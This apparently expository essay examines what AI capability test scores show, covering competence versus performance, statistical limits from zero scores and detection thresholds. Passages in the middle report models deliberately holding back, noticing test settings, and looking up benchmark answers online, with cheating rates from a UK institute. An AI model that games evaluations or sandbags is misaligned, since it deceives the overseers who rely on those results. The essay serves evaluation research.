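# Whether AI capability evaluations measure competence or only what the test can detect

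## What a test score says about an AI model

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use such tests to decide whether a system is safe to deploy. Companies also use them to judge whether a system could take over a particular task. Many of the tests are for large language models, which are programs that have learned to continue a text by training on very large amounts of text. The result is usually a single number, such as the share of questions the model answered correctly. That number describes how one model did on one test, run in one way. The people who rely on it mostly want to know what the model could do elsewhere, and they can overestimate or underestimate this when they infer it from the score.

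### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. From the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Picking at random according to the probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) explains that a temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, while a temperature of 0 makes the model take the most probable token every time. If only two tokens are possible, with raw scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88% at 0.5 and about 62% at 2.

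A model can therefore answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. Part of the remaining variation comes from providers processing many users' requests in batches, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

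In pre-training, an AI model learns from billions or trillions of examples. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given an exam question, it may answer or write another exam question, since either could plausibly come next. Post-training then turns it into an assistant through further training on chosen examples and rewards for desirable outputs, and can also teach it to refuse some requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two later additions that can affect test scores. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Scaffolding, or a harness, is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. A score therefore reflects a combination of model, settings and software, and the same model may score differently with a different harness.

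### Benchmarks, items and scoring

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and treated each as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the stored one. Each question is called an item, and each attempt at it is called a trial.

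Bean and colleagues found that exact matching was the most common scoring method, used in 81.3% of the benchmarks, alone or with other methods. It is easy to run, but it may reject "1/2" when the reference answer is "0.5". About 40% of the benchmarks used multiple choice at least in part, which is easy to mark, but random guessing scores above zero (25% on average with four options). For programming, evaluators often use unit tests, short programs that run the model's code and check that it behaves as required. Longer answers need a judge, and 13.0% of the benchmarks used human raters while 17.1% used language models.

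A model used to grade answers can make mistakes. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked structured physics questions with a mean fractional error of about 0.19 without a reference solution. Giving it a correct solution cut the error to 0.11, while giving it a false one raised the error to about 0.36.

### From the score to the ability

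In a hypothetical evaluation, a model attempts 50 hard programming tasks, once each. It has thirty minutes per task and no internet access, and it must return each program in a prescribed format. Unit tests decide whether each program passes, and the model scores 0.

If a model passes none of 50 programming tasks, the conclusion that it cannot write programs of that kind is an inference that needs further premises about the tasks, the conditions and the scoring. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue more generally that anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of what capability is and how it shows in a test. A capability, here, is what a model can do under suitable conditions. Because it cannot be measured directly, as a person's height can, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*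 (2026) calls it a construct, the social scientists' term for such quantities. Linguists and psychologists draw a similar distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, the behaviour on a given occasion.

How much we can infer about a model from its test score depends on the test's validity and reliability. Validity is how well the test measures what its makers claim it measures, and reliability is how consistently it would give the same result if repeated. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues read, 53.4% offered some evidence of validity and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

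Reliability is the easier of the two to examine, because an evaluator can run the test again. Repeat runs matter most for small tests. According to *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a public ranking of models, in late 2025 used ten runs of a 30-item mathematics test but only one of a test with more than 12,000 items. Repeat runs add trials but no new questions, so ten runs of the 50 programming tasks would give 500 trials but still cover only 50 tasks. For this reason, *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is less certain because the set is only a sample. An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model's answers are. One group of models averaged roughly 83% both on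 word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but their answers to any single question varied more in the logic task.

Repetition cannot cure a validity problem, and the arithmetic of classical test theory shows why. That theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, treats a result as

observed score = true score + random error,

where the errors average out to zero. The "true score" is only the average that the test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the test or of equivalent ones. If the answer format defeats the programming model every time, its true score on this test is 0, however well it programs. Jo and Wilson therefore add further terms to the equation for AI models, for the wording of the question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context, none of which averages out when an evaluator repeats an identical test.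 They checked the wording term with seven small open models on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 combinations, the original wording gave a systematically different score from the average over rewordings, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. Fifteen points would not turn a strong programmer into a zero, but wording is just one of the terms.

### Explanations for a score of zero

The most direct explanation for a low score is that the model lacks the ability and would fail such tasks under any conditions an evaluator could reasonably arrange.

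A model that fails all 50 tasks may still have some ability, if all of them are too hard for it. A model that can write a sorting routine and a model that cannot write a working line of code will both score 0 on tasks that take an expert a day. Test designers call this a floor effect, where scores bunch at the bottom and differences in ability below that point do not show. The model could also have a small chance of success on each task and still fail all 50.

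The model may have failed for a reason unrelated to programming, such as the prescribed format, the thirty-minute limit or the lack of internet access. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require structured output formats, which can themselves be difficult for models, and they recommend that evaluators test formatting separately or allow retries.

The programs may also have been correct but scored as failures, for instance because a unit test checked for a function name that the instructions never gave. Evaluators have found such faults in real benchmarks.

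Finally, the model may have refused the tasks or made a weaker attempt than it could. Refusals are plausible if the tasks resemble hacking, and a model may refuse a task in one run but not in another. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, agreed with the verdict from five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Holding back is harder to spot than refusal because the transcript may look like a genuine failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often than a year earlier.

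These explanations come apart when an evaluator changes one thing about the test and leaves the rest alone.

| Explanation for the 0 | Add easier tasks | Relax the format or time limit, or add tools | Re-mark the old answers by hand | Get the model to make a full attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Stays at 0 on any task that needs the ability | Stays at 0 | Stays at 0 | Stays at 0 |
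| It has some ability, below the level of the tasks | Rises as the tasks get easier | Little change | Stays at 0 | Little change |
| Format, time or missing tools stopped it | Stays at 0 where the same obstacle remains | Rises | May turn up sound programs in the wrong format, or unfinished ones | Stays at 0 |
| The scorer marked right answers wrong | Stays at 0 where the scorer has the same fault | Stays at 0 | Rises | Stays at 0 |
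| The model declined or held back | Stays at 0 where it declines those tasks too | Little change | Turns up refusals or weak attempts | Rises |

Inability is the only explanation for a low score under which no change to the test would help. The evidence for inability is therefore that evaluators changed the test and the score didn't improve, and this evidence is stronger when they have tried a wider range of changes. A model can also fail for several reasons at once. If the format is wrong and the time is too short, fixing only one of these may leave the score at 0, and an evaluator who stops there will wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

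The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to read the transcripts of failed attempts, which often show misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals that the average score hides. This is the least expensive step and comes before any new run. The Network also warns that an evaluator who tries many prompts on the same 50 tasks and reports the best result may have found a prompt that suits those tasks by luck. It asks evaluators to use separate items for the search for better conditions and for the reported score, and counts failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

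### High scores without the ability

Suppose the next version of the model passes 40 of the 50 tasks. It may have learned to program, or the tasks and their solutions may have been in its training data. Fodor (2025) argues in *Line Goes Up?* that this problem is widespread, because published benchmarks soon end up in training data and developers tune their models towards them. Even a model that hasn't seen the exact answers can learn patterns in how a benchmark phrases its questions. Fodor cites an older result in which GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 65% on a public set of physics questions and 26% on new questions generated by the testers. Part of such a drop could come from the new questions being harder, so the comparison needs old and new questions of equal difficulty.

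Fodor also points out that models did about as well on the hardest part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as on the easier part, whereas human experts outscored non-experts by much more on the hard questions. He suspects that the models rely on superficial heuristics. In 22 more recent models, NIST found that the difficulty labels assigned by GPQA's writers were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that humans and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate. Neither explanation implies that the models lack the knowledge. If people assigned the label "hard" in the invented test, the finding is also a reason not to assume that those questions are hard for a model.

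Models that can use tools have a more direct shortcut because they can look the answer up. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models searching online for benchmark answers, and that performance fell by about 15% once the company blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks. In its own tests on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which the model must find a hidden string, NIST identified three cases in which GPT-5 took the solution from the internet. Newer models still do this. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) gives the UK AI Security Institute's rates for cyber evaluations, which ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. It is unclear whether stronger models do this more. The British institute saw no clear link with capability and put more weight on how developers had trained each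 model. But NIST also describes work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who used deliberately impossible tasks and found that more capable models generally cheated more.

### What the errors cost

In science, either mistake produces false claims about what a type of model can learn. Researchers may drop a working method because they read a floor effect as inability, or build on a flawed one because they mistook memorised answers for reasoning. Bean and colleagues list misdirected research and policy poorly supported by evidence among the consequences of weak links between tests and the phenomena they are meant to measure.

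Overstating and understating a model's ability can cause different harms. If a test overstates it, a hospital or software firm may give the model work it cannot do, or a developer may restrict a harmless system. If a test understates a dangerous ability, the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs, and cannot recall it if anyone can download the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release results often seem to overstate practical usefulness, and also warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. But a score of zero on a test for such an ability permits release, so a company racing its competitors has little incentive to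 look for faults in the test.

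## What it means to have a capability

The claim that a model can write programs extends to tasks no evaluator has set, and it may be true even if the model failed its last test. Linguists faced the same difficulty with human speakers, whose knowledge of a language goes beyond the sentences they produce. They called this knowledge competence and its use performance, and AI researchers now use the same terms.

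### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky introduced the terms "competence" and "performance" in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is how the speaker uses it on particular occasions. Tiredness, distraction and limited memory affect performance but not competence. English speakers easily understand "The rat the cat bit died", but few can follow "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" on first hearing, even though it only applies the same rule twice. On Chomsky's view, they know the rule but don't have enough memory to apply it twice.

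In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues for separating performance from competence when comparing people with machines. Machine-learning systems come close to human accuracy on many tasks but fail in ways that no person would. Firestone asks which of these failures reveal a deep difference in capacity and which are superficial.

A low score may have a cause other than a lack of ability, and Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that language model researchers tend to overlook this. One of their cases concerns sentences much like the one about the rat. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the prompt,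 the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

Psychologists who study people apply the distinction in both directions. A student can pass an exam by cheating, without knowing the material, or fail it because of nerves despite knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf claim that researchers who study language models mostly use the distinction to discount successes and seldom to excuse failures. For example, the essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* lists reasons why benchmark scores may overestimate real ability, including that a model can piece an answer together from similar text in its training data.

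Millière and Rathkopf suspect that the imbalance comes from a reasonable wish to stop people from seeing human qualities in machines. They argue from individual cases rather than counts, so "mostly" is an informed impression. The claim probably fits safety testing less well than academic work on cognition. For example, the International Network advises searching failed transcripts for formatting errors and refusals, so that testers don't mistake these for a lack of capability.

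Millière and Rathkopf name two biases. Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that failing a test of a competence always shows that the competence is missing. Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that when a model succeeds by a different method from a person's, its solution cannot be general. A model with a general method of addition can add even if no school teaches that method, whereas a model that relies on a giant table of stored sums cannot, because it has no answer for a sum outside the table.

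A comparison between AI and humans can also be flawed on the human side. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* observes that critics examine the machine's performance sceptically but rarely ask how researchers chose and scored the human equivalent. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the resulting bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring non-humans against an inflated picture of human abilities.

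### The argument from failure

The inference from a failed test to a missing ability has three steps:

1. The model failed the test.
2. If the model had the ability, it would have passed.
3. Therefore the model lacks the ability.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and the first is usually easy to check. The second is about the test as well as the model. In the invented evaluation with 50 programming tasks, it depends on assumptions that rule out other explanations for a score of zero, such as that the tasks are not too hard and that the scorer accepts correct programs. The failure therefore shows that the model lacks the ability or that at least one of these assumptions is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about physics in 1906, when he argued that an experiment tests a hypothesis only together with assumptions about the instruments.

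A better test can make these assumptions safer, but it still needs them. For example, an evaluator might first give the model an easy task in the required format to confirm that the format is not an obstacle. The second premise then depends on the assumption that a format that works for ten lines of code also works for a thousand. Animal research has the same problem. In the mirror test, an animal shows that it recognises itself by removing a mark from its body, but Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal may recognise itself and not care about the mark.

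In Jo and Wilson's equation for test scores, θ is the true performance and s is the effect of the wording. Adding any number c to θ and subtracting it from s leaves the predicted scores unchanged. A model that scores 60% might have a true performance of 70% and lose ten points to the wording, or a true performance of 50% and gain ten. Testing many rewordings, as they do, separates the two only if we assume that wording effects average out to zero across all the natural ways of asking a question. That assumption is sensible, but it is still an assumption about the test, and it holds for their estimate only if the rewordings they try are typical of the natural ones.

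### Success on condition of trying

If a model can fail at a task it is able to do, a definition of ability has to cover what the model would do in other circumstances. Philosophers since G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century have proposed that being able to do something means that one would do it if one tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They use "the model" only for the mathematical function that turns tokens into scores for the next token. Everything else, including the prompt, the sampling settings and any tools, belongs to the background conditions. On their analysis, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

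"Trying" here does not require intentions. A model counts as trying to add if addition explains its output better than any rival explanation does. Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part test for this. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to always output 57 would fail the first part, because it would still answer 57 after the change to 24. A model instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60 might answer 57 by luck, but its answer would probably change when the question was reworded. An output can pass both parts and still be wrong, so the test can identify failed attempts as well as successful ones.

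The evaluator then discards the outputs that were not attempts and calculates the success rate among the rest. Suppose the programming model declines 45 of the 50 tasks, tries five and solves four. Its raw score is 8%, but its success rate when it tries is 80%. Five attempts are weak evidence, however, and the model may have declined the tasks it would have failed. Harding and Sharadin warn against making claims about a whole domain when the model attempts only a narrow range of tasks in it.

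The words "some background conditions" address a problem familiar from the philosophy of dispositions, which are properties such as fragility or solubility. Fragility cannot be defined simply as breaking when struck, because a fragile glass packed in foam does not break when struck but is still fragile. Philosophers say that the foam masks the fragility. Harding and Sharadin describe an AI counterpart, in which a perfect content filter stops every harmful text a model produces before it reaches the user. The model and filter together cannot deliver harmful text, but the model alone retains the ability. What the combined system can do matters to a company that sells access through its own website, but a company that publishes the weights has to consider the model alone, since whoever downloads them can leave out the filter.

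Harding and Sharadin also discuss a case that their definition handles badly. Suppose developers train a model so thoroughly that no prompt ever gets it to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. To fix this, they consider also requiring that the model have some practically available action that would lead to success, where an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. A model would then have the ability to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how likely it is to perform such an action.

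Harding and Sharadin's test also cannot distinguish between two abilities that always produce the same outputs. For example, a model that understands sentences might always produce the same outputs as one that is perfectly sensitive to which words occur together. They suggest that researchers may have to examine a model's internal workings to tell what best explains its behaviour.

### Hard cases

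Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random, whatever the user asks. It has some chance of producing any text, including a correct mathematical proof. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of producing one particular 100-token proof is about 1 in 10^470. If the proof did appear, the program "could" write it in the sense that it just had, but that sense would not help predict its behavior. The program is unreliable, and it would have picked tokens the same way if the user had asked for a recipe, so it does not count as trying to prove anything.

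A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts is harder to classify, and its success rate should first be compared with chance. Random guessing would open a five-digit combination lock at that rate, but it would almost never produce a correct 100-token proof. A model that writes such a proof once in 100,000 attempts must therefore have learned something relevant, even if it only memorized the proof. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability of solving a task within a computing budget, and sets two thresholds. Below the lower one, success is effectively impossible, and above the upper one, the model solves the task reliably. Between them, results vary greatly from attempt to attempt.

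Whether a rare success in that middle region is worth anything depends on the cost of an attempt and the cost of recognising a success. At one cent per attempt, a success rate of 1 in 100,000 means about $1,000 per proof on average. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs automatically might pay that. A doctor who had to read 100,000 diagnoses to find the right one would gain nothing from the same success rate. An attacker is in the mathematician's position if software can tell at once whether a break-in worked. Harding and Sharadin likewise let the required reliability vary with the ability, since for some harmful outputs a single situation in which the model produces them may be a concern. (Estimating such low rates takes statistics of its own.)

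A model may solve a class of problems only when the prompt has a certain form. Under the conditional analysis, this is still an ability, because one suitable set of conditions is enough. Harding and Sharadin distinguish two ways in which a prompt can help. A few solved examples can show the model which task to attempt, while a request to write out intermediate steps raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. A prompt can also contain the answer, in which case the model is only copying. The test for trying should reveal this, because the model's output will follow the text of the prompt even when the problem changes. Evaluators can guard against copying by fixing the prompt before they choose the problems, so that the prompt's writer could not have included the answers. A prompt that passes this check may still be very hard to find, in which case the model has the ability but most of its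 users cannot use it.

Harding and Sharadin strictly count a model before and after fine-tuning as two models, because fine-tuning changes the parameters and differs from the original training only in degree. But they allow that success after a small amount of fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. Suppose a model replies in English whenever a user asks for a Swahili translation. After fine-tuning on 10 sentence pairs, it translates thousands of new sentences, full of words that appear in none of the pairs. It cannot have learned those words from the 10 pairs, so it must have learned them earlier, and the fine-tuning only got it to use them. The same success after 10,000 pairs would be ambiguous, because those pairs might contain most of the vocabulary.

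The number of examples is only a rough guide to whether training taught a model an ability or elicited one it already had. Ten examples can teach a model ten new facts, while 10,000 examples of compliance with harmless requests may do little except stop it refusing. Training elicits an ability to the extent that the model can afterwards do things the examples could not have supplied, and teaches it to the extent that the examples did supply it. The distinction is less clear when a model learns quickly, since it may use other skills to work out a new method from ten examples. Experimenters can partly separate the two cases by using the same examples to train a comparison model that lacks the ability.

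### Defining an ability by its test

Defining a capability as the test score avoids these puzzles. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by surveying with light rays are strictly two concepts whose measurements happen to agree. An operationalist about AI would say that a model's "programming ability" is its result under a stated procedure, and that there is no further fact for the procedure to miss. The advantage is that two laboratories can settle a disagreement by running the procedure, and nobody can appeal to an ability that no result has shown.

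*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) comes close to strict operationalism, the view that an ability is defined by the procedure that measures it. The paper defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test samples, called capability slices. It also warns against reading a single failure as a missing capability, because the cause may be an unlucky generation, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that extracts the answer. Grouping samples deals with such accidents when they are isolated, but a fault that affects every sample in the group would produce a stable pattern of failure. To recognize that pattern as a fault, an evaluator needs an idea of the ability that is independent of the procedure, which strict operationalism does not allow. On that view, a model that loses all its marks to a broken scorer lacks the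 ability being measured.

Strict operationalism also creates a separate ability for each version of a test. Programming with a thirty-minute limit and programming with a forty-minute limit become two abilities, and we can't infer anything about one from a score for the other without a further argument. Harding and Sharadin add that benchmarks cannot be part of the definition of an ability, since most abilities have no benchmark. For example, nobody has built one for organising a particular person's calendar, but the claim that a model can do it can still be true or false. Other abilities, such as making a new scientific discovery, do not suit any test whose right answers are fixed in advance.

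They still follow the operationalist in part. They make every claim relative to a stated choice of tasks and a stated standard of success, and leave only the background conditions unspecified. Two people who mean different things by "programming" are therefore making different claims.

### Hidden competence and how to test for it

Leaving the conditions open creates a problem that operationalists do not have. If a model has an ability whenever it would succeed under some conditions, no finite number of failures can refute the claim that it has the ability, because a defender can always propose another prompt, a longer time limit or a better tool. Critics can likewise attribute any success to memorised answers or similar text in the training data. A claim that can be defended against every possible result cannot help predict what the model will do.

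Part of the answer is to state the conditions and the effort allowed in the claim itself. Instead of "this model can solve such tasks", the claim might be "with a Python interpreter, up to 1,000 attempts per task and a prompt that took no more than a week to write, this model solves at least 10% of such tasks". Results on a fair sample of tasks can be strong evidence against that claim. If the model fails and someone defending the claim asks for 10,000 attempts, they are making a new claim, and the evidence against the old one stands. Harding and Sharadin take a similar approach to models in use. For a commercial chatbot, they hold fixed everything the developer controls and let only the prompt vary, because users can change nothing else. They also suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the computing power needed for fine-tuning.

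The limits have to suit the purpose of the test. If the concern is a criminal group that would spend $1 million, a failure after $1,000 of attempts leaves most of the question unanswered. Evaluators can still check whether the claim holds within its limits.

A claim of hidden ability also needs evidence other than the failure it is meant to explain. A dispute over analogies shows how this can work. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) gave language models letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" and found that they matched or beat the average person. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) rearranged the alphabet, saw performance fall and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the rearranged version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models of the time did badly without a tool for running code.

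That reply can be tested, though without tests it could be a rescue of the kind the objection describes. If it is right, the models should do badly when asked only to count positions, and they should solve the rearranged puzzles when a Python interpreter does the counting. If either prediction failed, the reply would be much weaker. If both held, some critics might still insist that counting steps is part of reasoning by analogy, since people have to keep track of the steps too. But the two sides would then agree about what the models can do with and without the tool, and would disagree only about whether to call it reasoning by analogy.

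Millière and Rathkopf propose that a task demand is external to an ability if the resulting failure is caused by parts of the system that play no role in its successes. Researchers have to look inside the model to apply this test. In work they cite, Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network developed a general method while it still held answers memorised earlier in training, and those answers held down its score on new sums until further training removed them. The researchers found the method inside the network, so their evidence for the hidden competence did not depend on explaining away a low score.

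Internal evidence can also mislead. Millière and Rathkopf caution that researchers can sometimes extract information from a network that the network does not use to produce its answers. Finding that a model stores the facts a task requires therefore does not show that it can do the task. Researchers can get stronger evidence by altering the mechanism they think performs the task and checking whether the model's answers change as predicted.

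## What a score of zero rules out

Failing all 50 programming tasks limits how high a model's success rate could be, but doesn't show that the rate is zero. The limit depends on the number of attempts, so an evaluator can work out before the test how many attempts it will take to support a claim.

### The highest success rate that fits a zero

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability p and that no attempt influences another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 10%, 50 failures in a row have a probability of about 0.5%, which makes 10% hard to believe. If p is 2%, the probability is 36%, and the failures are no surprise. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate under which a result this poor would occur less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate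 that remains:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 50 attempts, the ceiling is 5.8%. This is a 95% confidence limit, meaning that an evaluator who always uses this formula will set the ceiling below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

The "rule of three" approximates the ceiling as 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

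| Attempts, all failed | Exact ceiling | Rule of three | Chance that a model with a 1% success rate would also score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 90% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 61% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | Practically none |

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact formula for small drug trials and use it to calculate how many patients a trial needs. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, the investigators can say with 90% confidence that the treatment brings the rate below 31%. By the same method, an evaluator who wants to rule out a success rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence needs 2,995 consecutive failures. Ruling out a rate of one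 in a million takes about three million consecutive failures.

The formula accounts only for chance. When a trial has found no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. In the programming test, p is the probability that the scorer records a success. If the unit tests reject every correct program, more attempts will only lower the ceiling on p toward 0.

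### Repeating a task or adding tasks

Fifty failures at one task limit a model's success rate on that task to 5.8% but don't limit its success rate on other tasks. One failure at each of 50 tasks limits the model's average success rate on tasks of that kind, provided that the evaluator drew the 50 at random. The average doesn't show how the successes are spread. A model with an average of 5% might have a 5% chance on every task, or it might always solve one task in 20 and never solve the rest.

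If the evaluator now gives the model ten attempts at each of the 50 tasks and all 500 fail, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.6%. That ceiling holds for the average success rate on these 50 tasks, but not necessarily for the wider population of tasks. If the model had a 5% chance on every task, 500 straight failures would have a probability below one in 100 billion. But if it always solved one task in 20 and always failed the rest, a random draw of 50 tasks would miss all the solvable ones 7.7% of the time, however many attempts the model had at each. Unless the evaluator knows which case is closer to the truth, the safe ceiling for the population is still 5.8%.

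In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study more generally what a limited number of queries can establish about a whole family of tasks. Testing a random sample of tasks from one population supports a claim about average performance over that population, whatever goes on inside the model. If there are many unrelated kinds of task, the number of queries needed can grow in proportion to the number of kinds, because results on one kind give no information about another. Wu and colleagues prove that testing a system from the outside cannot, in general, establish a claim about every task, such as that it adds any two numbers correctly, because all its errors may lie in a small set of tasks that nobody tried.

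Their proof is about hidden errors in a system that looks perfect, but a system that looks incapable can have hidden successes in the same way. If a model can solve only one programming task in a million, a random sample of 50 tasks will almost certainly contain none that it can solve. To find the tasks it can solve, an evaluator needs some idea of where to look.

### Detection limits when guessing earns marks

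A model that picks answers at random on a multiple-choice test still scores above zero. Chemists have a similar problem with instruments that give a small reading even when the target substance is absent. Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), addressed this problem in a 1968 paper. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* recounts that he applied eight published definitions of "detection limit" to the same measurement of radioactivity and got answers that differed by a factor of nearly 1,000.

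Currie separated two quantities that chemists had been confusing. The critical level is the reading above which a chemist may claim the substance is present. The detection limit is the true amount that will reliably produce such a reading, and it must be larger because readings scatter around the true amount. Chromatography Online's *The Limit of Detection* describes a laboratory with a critical level of 2 parts per billion. If it receives many samples that each contain exactly that amount, it will report the substance as absent in about half of them. The critical level is 1.64 standard deviations of the background and the detection limit is 3.29 when the background is well known, its scatter is constant, and the chemist accepts a 5% risk each of a false positive and a false negative.

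The same reasoning applies to a test of 100 questions with four options each. A model that guesses on every question averages 25 correct answers. It gets 32 or more about 6.9% of the time and 33 or more about 4.5% of the time, so the critical level at the 5% standard is 33.

If the questions are a random sample from a subject, a model that knows 10% of the answers in that subject and guesses the rest will average 32.5 correct and reach 33 only about half the time. A model that knows 15% averages about 36 and reaches 33 about 78% of the time. (If it knows exactly 15 of the 100 answers, the figure is 83%.) The probability of reaching 33 is the detection rate for a model with that much knowledge, and statisticians call it the power of the test. For a detection rate of 95%, the model has to know about 21% of the subject, so a model can score at chance level on this test and still know a fair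 amount. Using 1,000 questions lowers the detection limit to about 6%.

Examiners have long used a correction for guessing to turn such scores into estimates of knowledge. If s is the share of correct answers and c is the chance level, the estimated share of answers that the test-taker knows is

(s − c) / (1 − c).

Correcting for guessing turns a score of 33% on four-option questions into about 11%. The correction makes the average score from pure guessing zero, but it magnifies random variation as much as it magnifies differences in scores, so it doesn't change the detection limit. A model that guesses every answer and happens to score 33% also gets a corrected score of about 11%, as if it knew that share of the answers.

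The correction also assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or picks evenly among all the options. A model that can always eliminate two of four options and guesses between the rest scores 50%, which the correction converts to knowing a third of the answers. A model that prefers a common misconception to the right answer may score below 25%, which makes the estimate negative.

Programming tasks are simpler in this respect because random text almost never passes a good set of unit tests. NIST notes that when the background is exactly zero, any count is evidence of a signal, and the detection limit is 3.00 expected counts, which is the rule of three again. A single success therefore shows that the model can sometimes do the task, and the evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing at least one if the test is long enough to expect three. For a model with a 1% success rate, that means 300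 attempts.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

If a single success is so informative, an evaluator can keep testing until one appears. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a method called PassUntil. The evaluator first chooses a number of successes, r, which in practice is 1 or 2. The model then generates answers, and a program checks each one immediately, until r have passed. If this took K attempts, the estimated success rate for the item is r/K. Harder items take more attempts, so to prevent endless runs, Hu and colleagues allowed at most 10,000 per item on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and 100,000 on their other tasks.

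The researchers used PassUntil on two series of models they had trained, with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These models were small even by 2023 standards. The smallest had success rates of around one in 100,000, which a normal test would record as zero. On one HumanEval problem, the three smallest models in a series never succeeded, while the next three succeeded in 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of attempts. With one attempt each, all six would most likely have scored 0, and the improvement would have gone unnoticed.

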